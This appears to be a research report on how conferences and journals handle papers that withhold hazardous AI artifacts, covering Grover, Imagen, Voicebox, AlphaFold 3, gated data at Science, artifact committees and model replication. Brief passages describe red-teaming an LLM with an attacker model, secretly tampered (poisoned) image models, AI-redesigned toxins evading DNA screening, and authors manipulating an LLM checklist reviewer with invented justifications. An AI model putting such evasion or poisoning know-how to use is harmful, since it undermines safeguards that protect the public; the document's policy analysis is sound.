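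The current NeurIPS checklist could support a better comparison, because it has separate items for code and safeguards and requires a justification for each answer. Researchers with access to the rejected papers could compare teams that cite misuse with teams that cite company policy or lack of time. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which volunteers had a language model comment on their checklist answers for 234 papers before submitting them. Goldberg and colleagues did not examine acceptance, but they found that an author could make the model significantly more lenient by having an AI rewrite the justifications, sometimes with invented content. A study based on justifications would have to allow for the possibility that the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

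## How venues have treated papers that withheld material for safety

No statistics cover papers that withheld material for safety as a separate group, so the best evidence on how venues treat them comes from individual cases. NeurIPS accepted three well-known ones, Grover, Imagen and Voicebox. The journal *Nature* published a fourth, AlphaFold 3, though safety was only one of the reasons people gave for withholding material. The four teams differed widely in how much they made available to outsiders when they announced their models.

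| Model | Code | Weights | Could outsiders try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 2019 | Public | Smaller versions public, largest for approved teams | Yes, in an online demo |
| Imagen, 2022 | Withheld | Withheld | No, only example pictures |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | No, only audio samples |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Withheld, with pseudocode instead | Withheld | Yes, on a server for non-commercial use |

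### Grover at NeurIPS 2019

Grover is a language model from the University of Washington that writes fake news articles and also detects them. Given some details of an article, such as its headline, date and website, it fills in the rest. In June 2019 the team published the code and the weights of the smaller versions. It shared the weights of the largest version, Grover-Mega, only with research teams that applied, and more than 30 received them. Researchers also had to request RealNews, the dataset of news articles used to train the model, although the team published code for rebuilding it.

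In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers, the Grover paper's first author, mostly explained why the team had released so much. Grover could not yet write news as well as a person, and it could recognise its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy. Grover-Mega had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could afford to build something larger. Researchers working on defences needed the weights because the best available detector was Grover itself with some extra training.

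Zellers was not satisfied with the application process, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group might choose quite different rules. Zellers wanted the field to agree on norms, and suggested that authors could share the code of a smaller model while reviewers voted on whether to release the full weights.

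The public reviews, NeurIPS's *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), contain little about any of this.

| | On release | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Hoped that "any credible team of researchers" would get the dataset | The paper blurred the difference between machine-written and untrue articles |
| Reviewer 2 | Thought the paper added to an important discussion about releasing such models | The model was only a modification of GPT-2, and no single contribution was very significant |
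| Reviewer 3 | Expected the released model and dataset to have a huge impact | Parts of the analysis were unclear |

None of the three reviewers objected to the restrictions on Grover-Mega. Reviewer 1 noticed that the authors had not promised to publish the dataset, and hoped they would, but did not make release a condition. Reviewer 3 wrote as though the team had already released everything, and listed the expected impact under the paper's significance. This is some evidence that release helped the paper with at least one reviewer. The authors' concern about misuse helped it less. Reviewer 1 welcomed the discussion of ethics, but rated its significance as low and called it underwhelming.

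The area chair's summary, which NeurIPS also published, does not mention release. The area chair called the work important and timely and asked the authors to distinguish more clearly between text written by a computer and text meant to misinform.

NeurIPS accepted the Grover paper. On 17 September 2019 the team announced the acceptance and, in the same note, made Grover-Mega available to everyone without an application. In *Grover*, the guide to their code, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) wrote that a full release would do little harm because several months had passed since the preprint and other groups had since published large language models. They did not mention any request from the conference. The RealNews dataset was still available only on request.

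Grover is a mild test of how reviewers treat withholding, because the team restricted only one set of weights, for about three months, and reviewers could study the code, the smaller models and a demo.

### Imagen at NeurIPS 2022

Google's Imagen turns a written description into a photorealistic picture. Its developers released no code, weights or public demo. Saharia, Chan and colleagues explained in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that people could use such models for harassment and misinformation.

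The Imagen team also had reasons for withholding material that had little to do with misuse. About 400 million of Imagen's 860 million training examples came from LAION-400M, a public dataset in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the team's preliminary tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at depicting people than other subjects. Raters asked to choose the more realistic of two pictures preferred Imagen's to a real photograph about 39% of the time overall, and about 44% of the time when the pictures contained no people.

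This last reason somewhat weakens the first, since a model that draws people badly is less useful for harassing them. The team seems to have thought that Imagen was both too easy to misuse and not good enough for the public. Google Research also cited the risk of harmful stereotypes on its *Imagen* website as a reason not to release the model without further safeguards.

The Imagen paper answered "no" on the NeurIPS checklist when asked whether it included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce its main results. It gave no explanation beside the answer, though the main text gives the reasons at length. It answered "yes" on training details. It also supplied DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories for comparing image models, so other researchers could run the same test on their own models. Some of the prompts came from earlier work and from Reddit. Nobody outside Google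 could run Imagen to check its scores, and more than half of its training data came from internal datasets.

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Saharia and colleagues and included it in that year's awards announcement (NeurIPS, 2022). The paper's conference page labels it an "Outstanding Paper". Reviewers may have marked it down for the missing code, but the award shows that NeurIPS does not treat full withholding as disqualifying.

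Imagen's award also suggests that reviewers and award committees read the scoring guidance loosely. Imagen gave outsiders less to check than the hypothetical image team, which provided a hosted copy and still seemed unlikely to earn the highest score under the 2026 form. Imagen's result was probably striking enough to outweigh the missing artifacts.

Saharia and colleagues planned to explore a framework for balancing the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access. Google has since sold access to newer Imagen models without publishing their weights, while outside programmers have reimplemented the original from the paper. The 2022 decision to withhold the original therefore protected a future product as well as the public. The later sales don't prove that the safety reasons were insincere, because a company can put filters on a paid service.

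### Voicebox at NeurIPS 2023

Meta's Voicebox can clone a voice from two seconds of recorded speech. It can also remove noise from a recording and replace misspoken words. In June 2023, Meta AI announced in *Introducing Voicebox* that it would not release the model or code "at this time" because of the potential for misuse. It did share audio samples and a research paper, which describes a classifier that can tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

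Meta gave little explanation for withholding Voicebox. The Independent's *Meta reveals new ‘Voicebox’ AI that is too risky to release* pointed out that Meta had named no specific harms, and supplied its own examples, such as scam calls and faked videos of news events. Voicebox's danger is obvious enough without a detailed threat model, but a reviewer would find it harder to accept the same two-sentence explanation for a model whose criminal uses were less obvious.

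Meta and the Grover team each built a generator and a way to detect its output, but they reached opposite conclusions about releasing the generator. Zellers argued that defenders needed it, while Meta withheld Voicebox and described its detector. A detector for Voicebox audio is of limited use while nobody outside Meta can generate that audio, though the same method may work for other voice models.

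*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) reported that 1.9% of the words in the model's English speech came out wrong in an automatic transcript, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E, a rival model from Microsoft. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main track, so the reviewers evidently did not consider the missing code a reason to reject it. As with Imagen, the decision alone can't show whether the missing code lowered the paper's scores.

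To compare Voicebox with VALL-E, which had also been withheld, the team obtained one of VALL-E's scores through personal communication and wrote its own version of VALL-E to measure its speed. A student who wanted to compare a new method with Voicebox would have a harder time, because large companies can usually get answers from each other and have engineers to rebuild a rival's model. Meta is not known to have released Voicebox since.

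### AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*

*Nature* published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code or the weights. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, which is useful for designing drugs. Researchers could submit their own molecules to a web server, but only for non-commercial work.

DeepMind's stated reason for offering AlphaFold 3 through a server was largely commercial. The company initially said that a server struck the right balance between access for research and protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints a *Nature* news report. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

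*Nature*, rather than DeepMind, brought up safety after the journal published AlphaFold 3 without code. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, explained that the editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, when they decide whether a paper must come with code. When authors can't share code openly, the editors look for alternatives, such as showing pseudocode to the reviewers. Skipper was describing the journal's general practice and did not identify a particular danger from AlphaFold 3. An opinion piece in Undark objected that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code.

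Roland Dunbrack, one of the reviewers of the AlphaFold 3 paper, repeatedly asked for the code. According to Retraction Watch, he never received it, and *Nature* published the paper anyway. Dunbrack and nine others, including Stephanie Wankowicz and Beltrao, then wrote a protest letter to the journal's editors. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, they reminded the editors how much other researchers had built on AlphaFold 2, whose code was open. More than 1,000 scientists signed it, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Wankowicz later told Science News that a computational product is hard to evaluate without the raw information (*The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*).

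DeepMind soon changed its mind and promised to release the code within six months. *Nature* defended its decision to publish the paper without the code in an editorial on 22 May, *AlphaFold3* (2024). According to Undark, the editors argued that publishing peer-reviewed work from companies helps to spread knowledge and lets others verify it, and that their policy allows them to decide whether authors must release all their code. The Undark writer could not see how anyone could verify the research without the tools, and thought that DeepMind's promise, made in a post on X, was vague and did not bind the company.

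DeepMind kept the promise. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list on 11 November, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. DeepMind released the weights only to applicants it approved, which took two or three days, and at first only academics could apply. These conditions would stop a rival drug company at least as effectively as they would stop someone planning a biological attack, which fits DeepMind's original explanation better than the journal's.

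*Nature*'s own rules probably contributed to the protest. Skipper described a long-standing policy meant to make data, materials and code available "upon reasonable request", and a reviewer's request seems to qualify. Critics could therefore accuse the journal of bending its policy for a famous company. NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer on code, so withholding Imagen's code required no exception.

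AlphaFold 3 also shows how a venue can weaken the case for withholding material by speaking too generally about safety. *Nature* mentioned biosecurity but did not name the danger or explain why pseudocode was safer than code, so readers could not judge the argument. The company cited its business interests, and the code came out six months later. *Science* has since published a paper with gated access to its hazardous material.

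### The papers NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds

Venues have also rejected papers because of possible harm. In 2020, when NeurIPS first asked all authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, the program chairs rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

The conference did not name the four papers, so outsiders can't tell how many raised a risk of misuse. Ethical objections can also concern consent, privacy or the treatment of the people who label data. It is also unclear whether withholding an artifact could have saved any of the papers, since leaving out the code would not have answered an objection to the purpose of the research.

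The four ethics rejections show that a cautious team faces risks either way, since withholding a model can lower a paper's review scores and releasing a dangerous one can get the paper flagged. NeurIPS rejected thousands of other papers that year for ordinary scientific reasons, so a team worried only about acceptance would probably focus more on the scores. But an ethics rejection is much harder to fix by revising the text.

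### Partial release in 2026

Some recent authors have avoided choosing between full release and none. Two preprints include completed NeurIPS checklists, though this doesn't mean the conference accepted them. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make language models more resistant to harmful requests by training them against a second model that writes such requests. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that someone has secretly tampered with.

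| | Yu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The defending model and its training code, test scripts, a sanitised archive of requests | Code and the commands for rerunning the experiments; the datasets were already public |
| Withheld | Weights of the attacking model | All the tampered models |
| Gated | The full archive, behind an agreement not to misuse it | Nothing |
| Open data and code (item 5) | Yes | Yes |
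| Safeguards (item 11) | Yes | Yes |

Yu and colleagues decided how to release each artifact based on its risk. They published the model that resists attacks but withheld the weights of the model that produces them. They published the archive with operational details removed, so readers can see what kinds of requests the team used without getting a working collection. Researchers who need the original can ask for it. The checklist answers mention an agreement but no vetting, so the request process is a weak barrier.

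Jin and colleagues divide their material more simply. They say they release no tampered models, to reduce the risk of misuse, and publish only the code needed to reproduce their results. Since the code and data are public, a skilled person could presumably make such a model again. Withholding the finished models is still useful, because people could otherwise get one from a public website without knowing what it is. Other researchers lose little, since they can repeat the experiments.

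Both teams answered "yes" on open data and code, although Yu and colleagues listed what they had withheld in their justification. The hypothetical image team, which withheld its weights and one training script, answered "no". NeurIPS does not define how much a team may leave out before "yes" becomes misleading, and authors have an obvious reason to prefer "yes". Searching the checklists for "no" answers would miss both preprints, so the answers on safeguards would be a better way to find papers that withheld something for safety.

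These teams gave reviewers much more material than Imagen and Voicebox did. A small group could do the same, since sanitising an archive or leaving out one set of weights needs no servers or legal department. The approach works only if the dangerous part can be separated from the evidence, so it suits a paper about defences, whose main result is the protected model, better than a paper whose whole contribution is the dangerous model.

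### What famous papers say about ordinary ones

NeurIPS accepted Grover, Imagen and Voicebox even though each withheld material for safety. These three examples don't establish how often such papers are accepted, because people remember them for their success. The best-known examples might be the same even if NeurIPS had rejected half of all papers that withheld something for safety.

Rejected papers are harder to find because their reviews stay private at ICML and often at NeurIPS. An author whose paper was rejected after a dispute about missing weights may well prefer to submit it elsewhere without that history. ICLR keeps a public archive of rejected submissions, so it is the most promising place to look for papers that withheld material and were rejected.

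A strong paper can also be accepted despite a penalty that would get a weaker one rejected. In an invented example, withholding code lowers a paper's score by half a point on the six-point NeurIPS scale, and papers need an average of 4 to get in. A paper that would have scored 5.5 still gets in with a 5, but one that would have scored 4.2 is rejected with a 3.7. Reviewers could have penalised Imagen in this way, and its acceptance would not reveal it.

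Large laboratories can also offer other kinds of evidence. The Imagen team collected dozens of human ratings for each picture in its main tests and compared its model with four others. DeepMind could run a public server for AlphaFold 3. Reviewers may trust a well-known laboratory more, and although submissions are anonymous, they can easily guess who built a model that has been in the news, such as Voicebox, which Meta announced months before the conference. A student with an unknown model and no money for a server has to rely much more on the code, data and model as evidence.

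The Undark writer made a related complaint about *Nature*, arguing that journals should hold large companies to the same standard as everyone else. The four cases can't show that such favouritism exists, because none includes a comparable paper from an unknown team. They are consistent with it, though, since the three company teams withheld the most.

Grover is a partial exception, because a university team wrote it and its first author was a student. But the team was fairly well known, and it had published nearly everything by the time of the conference. The StarCraft paper by Liu and colleagues is perhaps closer to an ordinary case. It gave only a vague reason for withholding its data and code, and NeurIPS still accepted it in 2024. So a paper doesn't need famous authors to be accepted, and apparently it doesn't need a convincing explanation either. One accepted paper doesn't show how likely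 acceptance is, though, and a simulated computer game probably worried reviewers less than a voice-cloning model would have.

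## Whether results can be checked without publishing the artifacts

A team with a model too dangerous to publish can still let a few people examine it in private. Reviewers can look at the artifacts in confidence, a committee can test them after acceptance, or an outside organisation can hold them and decide who gets a copy. Readers then have to trust whoever did the checking, and the team risks a leak.

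### Showing code to reviewers in confidence

Authors who don't intend to publish their code can still show it to NeurIPS reviewers, either by uploading it with the paper or by waiting for a reviewer to ask for it. Authors may not normally put links in their replies to reviewers, but if reviewers ask for code, they may send an anonymised link to the area chair. Waiting exposes the code to fewer people, but nobody checks it if no reviewer asks.

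Reviewers may use the code only to review the paper. NeurIPS forbids them to share it with anyone else or enter it into a language model that the conference has not approved. They may not use it in their own research until it is public and the authors have licensed that use. A reviewer who needs a colleague's help must have the colleague invited through OpenReview. Authors cannot tell whether a reviewer kept a copy, though, and the people best qualified to review a paper often work on competing papers.

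Reviewers decide how much to verify, and at NeurIPS in 2019 they did not open the code in most cases. A reviewer who does look may spot a mistake, but will rarely have the time or computing power to rerun a large experiment. Readers learn about such a check only if the reviewer mentions it in a published review.

Weights are harder to share this way. The 100MB upload limit leaves room for about 50 million weights at two bytes each, less than half the number in the smallest version of GPT-2. A team with a larger model would have to link to a download or, more safely, give reviewers access to a hosted copy.

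At ICML, authors can't upload anything that must stay private, because the files become public if the paper is accepted.

### What an artifact committee does

In artifact evaluation, a separate committee tests the artifacts of papers that a conference has already accepted. At the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS) in May 2026, for example, authors sent the committee a link or a software package, named the badges they wanted and explained how to run the experiments. According to the conference's *Call for Artifacts*, evaluators first check that they can open the artifact and run a minimal example, and then try to repeat the experiments in the paper. They know who the authors are and can ask them questions through the review website, but remain anonymous to the authors.

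| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is public |
| Functional | The artifact is documented and works |
| Reproduced | The committee obtained the paper's main results with it |

Most software papers should aim for all three badges, but ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* also offers the Functional and Reproduced badges together for artifacts that authors cannot make public. This is very close to what a cautious team needs, because the paper's first page shows that other people reran the experiments, and the code stays private. ACM CAIS does not permit evaluators to publish an artifact or keep any part of it, and it tells authors they may include proprietary models. The rules don't mention hazardous models, but they don't seem to exclude them.

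A Reproduced badge means that the code produces the reported numbers, not that the experiment was a fair test. If a team accidentally trained its model on the test data, the evaluators would get the same inflated score. Someone might find the mistake later if the code is public. Otherwise, readers depend on evaluators who had a few weeks and were mainly trying to get the program to run.

Even rerunning an experiment may be impossible for large models. In its reviewing guide for MICRO 2024, a computer architecture conference, cTuning warned that retraining a deep learning model can take weeks or months, so a committee may not be able to award the Reproduced badge. Evaluators usually asked for a small sample dataset instead. A sample can show that the software works, but it is weak evidence for a result that depends on full-scale training.

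ACM CAIS prefers artifacts that run on an ordinary laptop or desktop, but can arrange for evaluators to use special hardware, including the authors' own. A team could use this option to keep its model weights on its own machine, but the evaluators would then have to trust that the machine was running the model described in the paper.

### Why the committees are weak and hard to staff

These committees usually cannot reject a paper, because they start work after the conference has accepted it. MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, made evaluation optional in 2026, and its *Call for Artifact Evaluations* says that the outcome doesn't affect acceptance. A paper whose results nobody can reproduce appears without the badge, as does a paper whose authors never applied.

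The committees also rely on junior researchers. MLSys welcomes first-year PhD students as evaluators if they work in a relevant area. This is a sensible way to find people with time to install unfamiliar software, but letting them overrule the main reviewers would be awkward. A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the validity of the results, such as a missing library or the wrong graphics card.

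Large machine learning conferences would need thousands of evaluators to check their papers' artifacts. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, assigns at least two evaluators to each artifact, and CAIS asks each evaluator to review one or two. At those rates, NeurIPS would have needed at least 5,290 evaluators for the 5,290 papers in its 2025 main track, or about 2,600 if only the 49% of accepted papers with public code had taken part. It would have had to find them shortly after the main review, and many would have needed expensive hardware.

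An optional committee for papers that withhold something for safety would be far smaller, perhaps only a few dozen people, but they would have to be more experienced and trustworthy than the average volunteer. The current arrangements are not designed for such papers. MLSys, for example, promises to keep artifacts confidential but also tells authors to include a link to GitHub or a "similar public service" so that reviewers can get the code.

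### How security conferences handle artifacts that are too risky to publish

Computer security researchers often publish attacks, so their conferences have had to decide how to handle dangerous code. The USENIX Security 2027 rules are the most useful model for machine learning because they treat showing an artifact to reviewers separately from publishing it.

USENIX requires every submission to have an appendix on open science that lists the artifacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors can't provide them. It expects authors to publish their artifacts on acceptance, but accepts "adversarial risk", licensing restrictions and harm to the people studied as reasons not to. These authors should still submit the artifact to the reviewers if at all possible, and state in the appendix that it will remain private. USENIX gives confidentiality agreements and legal constraints as examples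 of reasons to leave an artifact out of the submission altogether. A team worried about misuse would therefore normally have to show reviewers the dangerous part.

USENIX accepts papers on the condition that authors release every submitted artifact that can be public, and its artifact committee checks that they have complied. Under its 2026 rules, if reviewers don't accept a reason for withholding an artifact, the authors must share it or have their paper rejected. USENIX's examples of acceptable ethical concerns included interview transcripts and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

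The 2026 committee had more power than most. secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, the conference's guide for authors, warned that USENIX would rescind the acceptance of papers that failed the availability check. But this check established only that the promised files were public, permanent and the same ones the reviewers had seen. Tests of whether the code worked and gave the right results remained optional.

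For sensitive files, USENIX recommended the restricted-access feature of Zenodo, a public research archive. Zenodo stores the file permanently, and the authors approve or refuse each request for access. Authors who used the feature to hide harmless material would lose their paper's acceptance.

These rules come close to the hazard exemption that the case for withholding implies. They allow risk as a reason to withhold, have reviewers judge it, and require authors to release the harmless remainder. They don't instruct reviewers to leave the paper's score unchanged, and they set no date for reconsidering the decision to withhold. For 2027, USENIX also made the ethics appendix optional, but authors who withhold something must still explain why in the open science appendix.

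Sharing artifacts with reviewers also risks a leak. USENIX forbids tracking on artifact links to protect reviewers' anonymity, so authors would have little chance of noticing if a link spread beyond the reviewers. The files must stay online until the deadline for final approval. In the first round for 2027, that meant more than 15 weeks, from 28 August to 15 December 2026.

Other security conferences vary widely. ACM CCS, one of the largest, has a similar system, and ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* makes the open-science appendix compulsory. Under the 2026 CCS template, authors may withhold artifacts if it would be dangerous to release attack methods too early. The template encourages them to supply partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts instead, so that reviewers can still assess the method. IEEE S&P's *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* only "strongly" encourages authors to share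 the artifacts of accepted papers in 2027.

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) specialises in attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them, but its 2025 call for papers, *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, has no section on open science or artifact evaluation and doesn't require authors to justify keeping code private. Authors must attach the reviews from the last conference that rejected the paper, so the SaTML reviewers will read any complaint in them about missing code.

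### How *Science* published a paper with gated data

If an artifact is not published, only reviewers and committees see it, and they see it once. Gated access can let other researchers check the work for years. The most elaborate example of gated access so far comes from biology.

Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for sequences that resemble known toxins and viruses. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software no longer reliably detected them. The researchers then improved the software, which greatly raised the detection rate. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

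The work started in late 2023, and the team kept it confidential while working with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to fix the weakness. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the project's leaders, said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the team disclosed the weakness to DNA companies worldwide around July 2024. A preprint followed in December 2024 and the paper in *Science* in October 2025. By then, companies could already install the improved software, which weakened the most obvious reason for secrecy.

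The team had withheld some details from the manuscript and explained why, but the peer reviewers at *Science* asked for some of them. Horvitz said that this request led the team to propose permanent gatekeeping, and *Science* accepted the compromise. *Nature*, by contrast, published AlphaFold 3 without giving its reviewer the code.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, runs the system. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how it works:

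- A researcher applies to IBBIS and states their identity, affiliation and intended use.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
- An approved applicant signs an agreement tailored to the request, including a promise not to disclose the material.
- IBBIS provides the data or code.

The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the Microsoft Research podcast that the team had asked how much each item would add to what people could already do with public tools. A list of redesigned proteins might save someone intending misuse from having to set up the software, but a list that also recorded which proteins the screening had caught would help considerably more. The team published other items because, by the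 same comparison, they would make little difference.

Readers without special access can read the paper, download a supplementary file and see how well the screening worked before and after the repair. They also know that the test covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Alexanian said the published version restored a lot of information missing from the preprint. But readers can't recalculate the detection rates without the sequences and the record of which ones the software flagged.

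The arrangement also lets IBBIS declassify material once the danger has passed, and lets another trusted organisation take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work permanently. According to Microsoft Research, no leading scientific journal had, to the team's knowledge, formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information before.

However, IBBIS, which controls access, is not fully independent. Its technical lead, Alexanian, is a co-author of the paper, and the endowment came from the company that led the research. A scientist who suspects that the results are wrong must therefore apply to an organisation that has some interest in the results being right. The expert committee reduces this problem, but Microsoft Research's announcement doesn't list the committee's members, set a deadline for decisions or offer rejected applicants an appeal. The non-disclosure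 terms might also prevent a critic from publishing the details that prove an error.

The agreement can't guarantee secrecy either, because once approved researchers have copies, IBBIS can only punish a leak after it happens. Most teams also couldn't afford a similar arrangement. A student can restrict access to a file on Zenodo for free, but then has to judge strangers' requests alone, much as the Grover team did in 2019.

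In a later paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four updated screening tools could recognise short fragments of the redesigned proteins. They published the selection procedure, the scoring formula and graphs of the results, and reported testing 5,505 hazardous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones. They withheld the supplementary data as a potential information hazard and again referred readers to IBBIS. In the graphs, they identified the tools' makers only by number, so a DNA company can't use the results to pick the best tool.

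Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study that tested the redesign method on harmless proteins. Other laboratories could repeat such an experiment without applying to anyone. The results are useful evidence about dangerous proteins only if those proteins respond to redesign in a similar way, but using a harmless substitute is probably the easiest way to let others check a risky result.

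### What leaked from OpenReview in November 2025

A break-in at OpenReview would expose less from ICLR authors than from authors elsewhere. ICLR papers are public during review, so authors have to remove any hazardous details before submission. They still depend on the website's security if they show code privately to reviewers.

On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organisers of ICLR 2026 learned of the OpenReview flaw that exposed confidential identities. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. An hour after that, the organisers heard that a dataset covering slightly over 10,000 submissions, or 45% of the conference, was circulating online. They also received reports that people might have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November (ICLR, 2025).

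The dataset linked papers to the names of their authors and reviewers, along with "other details" that ICLR did not specify. ICLR did not report a leak of code, weights or private links, so the incident isn't evidence that anyone obtained a confidential artifact.

One person used the leaked names to identify reviewers in comments on 600 papers, and ICLR found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. This is perhaps the most worrying part for a team with hazardous code, because a list of reviewers identifies people who may have copies of it. Someone who wanted the code could try to bribe or threaten a reviewer without breaking into anything.

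ICLR's response could also have hurt authors who relied on a private check. ICLR froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair and reset all reviews and scores to what they were before the discussion. If a reviewer had inspected a team's code during the discussion and raised the score, the team would have lost the increase, though the new area chair could still read the comments and consider them.

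ICLR sent requests to take down the dataset immediately, and all the public copies it knew of were offline by 1 December. Four days is fairly quick for a list of names, but it would be far too slow for a dangerous model, because people who had downloaded the weights would still have them. NeurIPS and ICML use the same website and keep their submissions closed during review, so a flaw that exposed files could do more damage there. Authors can limit that damage by giving reviewers a hosted copy that they can switch off if the link leaks.

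## Whether withheld code still prevents misuse

Keeping an artifact private protects people only while outsiders can't easily make their own. Making one used to require a skilled programmer willing to spend weeks on it. AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs for hours with little supervision, can now do some of that work.

### Who gains from publication

A paper on voice cloning can teach a fraudster and a bank the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which side can do more with it. Their factors look like this when applied to voice cloning:

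| Factor | Whose gain it affects | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they would get the knowledge anyway | Attackers and defenders | A fraudster who can already download a similar model gains little from another |
| Whether they can understand and apply it | Attackers and defenders | A fraudster who can't train a model gains little from code but a lot from weights |
| How many more people would look for a defence | Defenders | Publicity may bring more researchers to work on detectors |
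| Whether a good defence exists | Defenders | Banks can stop accepting voices as passwords, but families still answer the telephone |
| How hard the defence is to spread | Defenders | Every bank has to change its own system |

Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can send every user a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it fits. It fits badly when there is no flaw to fix, as Hagendorff also pointed out. The framework has no weights or threshold, so two sensible teams could use it and disagree.

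Zellers, by contrast, argued for releasing Grover on the grounds that defenders need the weights themselves. Zellers added in The Gradient that a website where researchers could only probe the model would either fail to stop misuse or hinder work on defences. Zellers also reported that Grover recognised 96% of GPT-2's news articles as fake without any training on them. This shows how useful a generator can be to defenders, but it also suggests that they don't need every generator, since Grover's weights helped them detect GPT-2's output. Defenders can also get weights through gated access, so their needs alone don't justify giving the weights to everyone.

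### How soon outsiders caught up

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model the same size as the GPT-2 version that OpenAI was still withholding. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and their model did about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI's paper described, and reduced the cost by adapting code that another team had released for its Grover model.

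Another student, Connor Leahy, had announced a rebuilt GPT-2 in June but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. This is slight evidence for Hagendorff's view that researchers copy one another's restraint, but one other team's release was enough to make that restraint irrelevant.

Programmers also wrote public code for Imagen and Voicebox from the papers alone. The code couldn't produce a good picture or voice until someone paid to train a model with it, so the date comparable weights became public is a better measure.

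| Withheld model | Comparable public weights | Gap | Cost of training | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | About $50,000 | Similar on most tests |
| Imagen, May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 months | About $600,000, by its developer's estimate | Somewhat worse on the usual measure of realism |
| Imagen, May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | 11 months | Not known | Slightly better on the same measure |
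| Voicebox, June 2023 | F5-TTS, October 2024 | 16 months | Over a week on eight high-end graphics cards, or a few thousand dollars | 2.4% of words wrong, against 1.9% for Voicebox on a different test |

Only OpenGPT-2 and DeepFloyd IF closely followed the design of the withheld model. Stable Diffusion used a different method, but the difference matters little to someone who wants to fake photographs.

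In all three cases, withholding delayed public access but did not prevent it. A delay can still be valuable if someone uses it to prepare defences, as the DNA companies did when they installed better screening software before the *Science* paper appeared. Neither Google nor Meta tied its decision to a defence that needed time to put in place. The price of training an equivalent model also keeps falling. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model of GPT-2's full size in a day for $672.

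Famous models probably make withholding look less effective than it is, because a public refusal to release a model attracts people who want to prove they can rebuild it. Few people would bother to rebuild an obscure model, and even Face2Face stayed hard to use for years. But lack of interest protects a model less when an AI agent can do the tedious work of rebuilding it.

### How PaperBench tests agents

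*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known test of whether agents can rebuild research from a paper. It gave agents 20 prominent papers from ICML 2024 and barred them from using the authors' code, so they had to write all the code themselves, including a script to run the experiments. The researchers then ran that script on a fresh machine so that an agent couldn't just type in the paper's numbers.

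For each paper, they and one of its authors divided the work into a tree of small requirements, 8,316 across all 20 papers. Some require that the code for a step looks correct, others that it ran, and others that the result matched the paper. A language model marks each requirement as pass or fail, and the score is a weighted average of these marks. A score of 21% therefore means that an agent did about a fifth of the work on a typical paper, not that it reproduced a fifth of the papers.

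Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main test, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% when the researchers prevented it from ending its attempts early. It scored 43.4% when they marked only whether its code looked right, without running anything, so writing plausible code was much easier than getting the experiments to work. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work.

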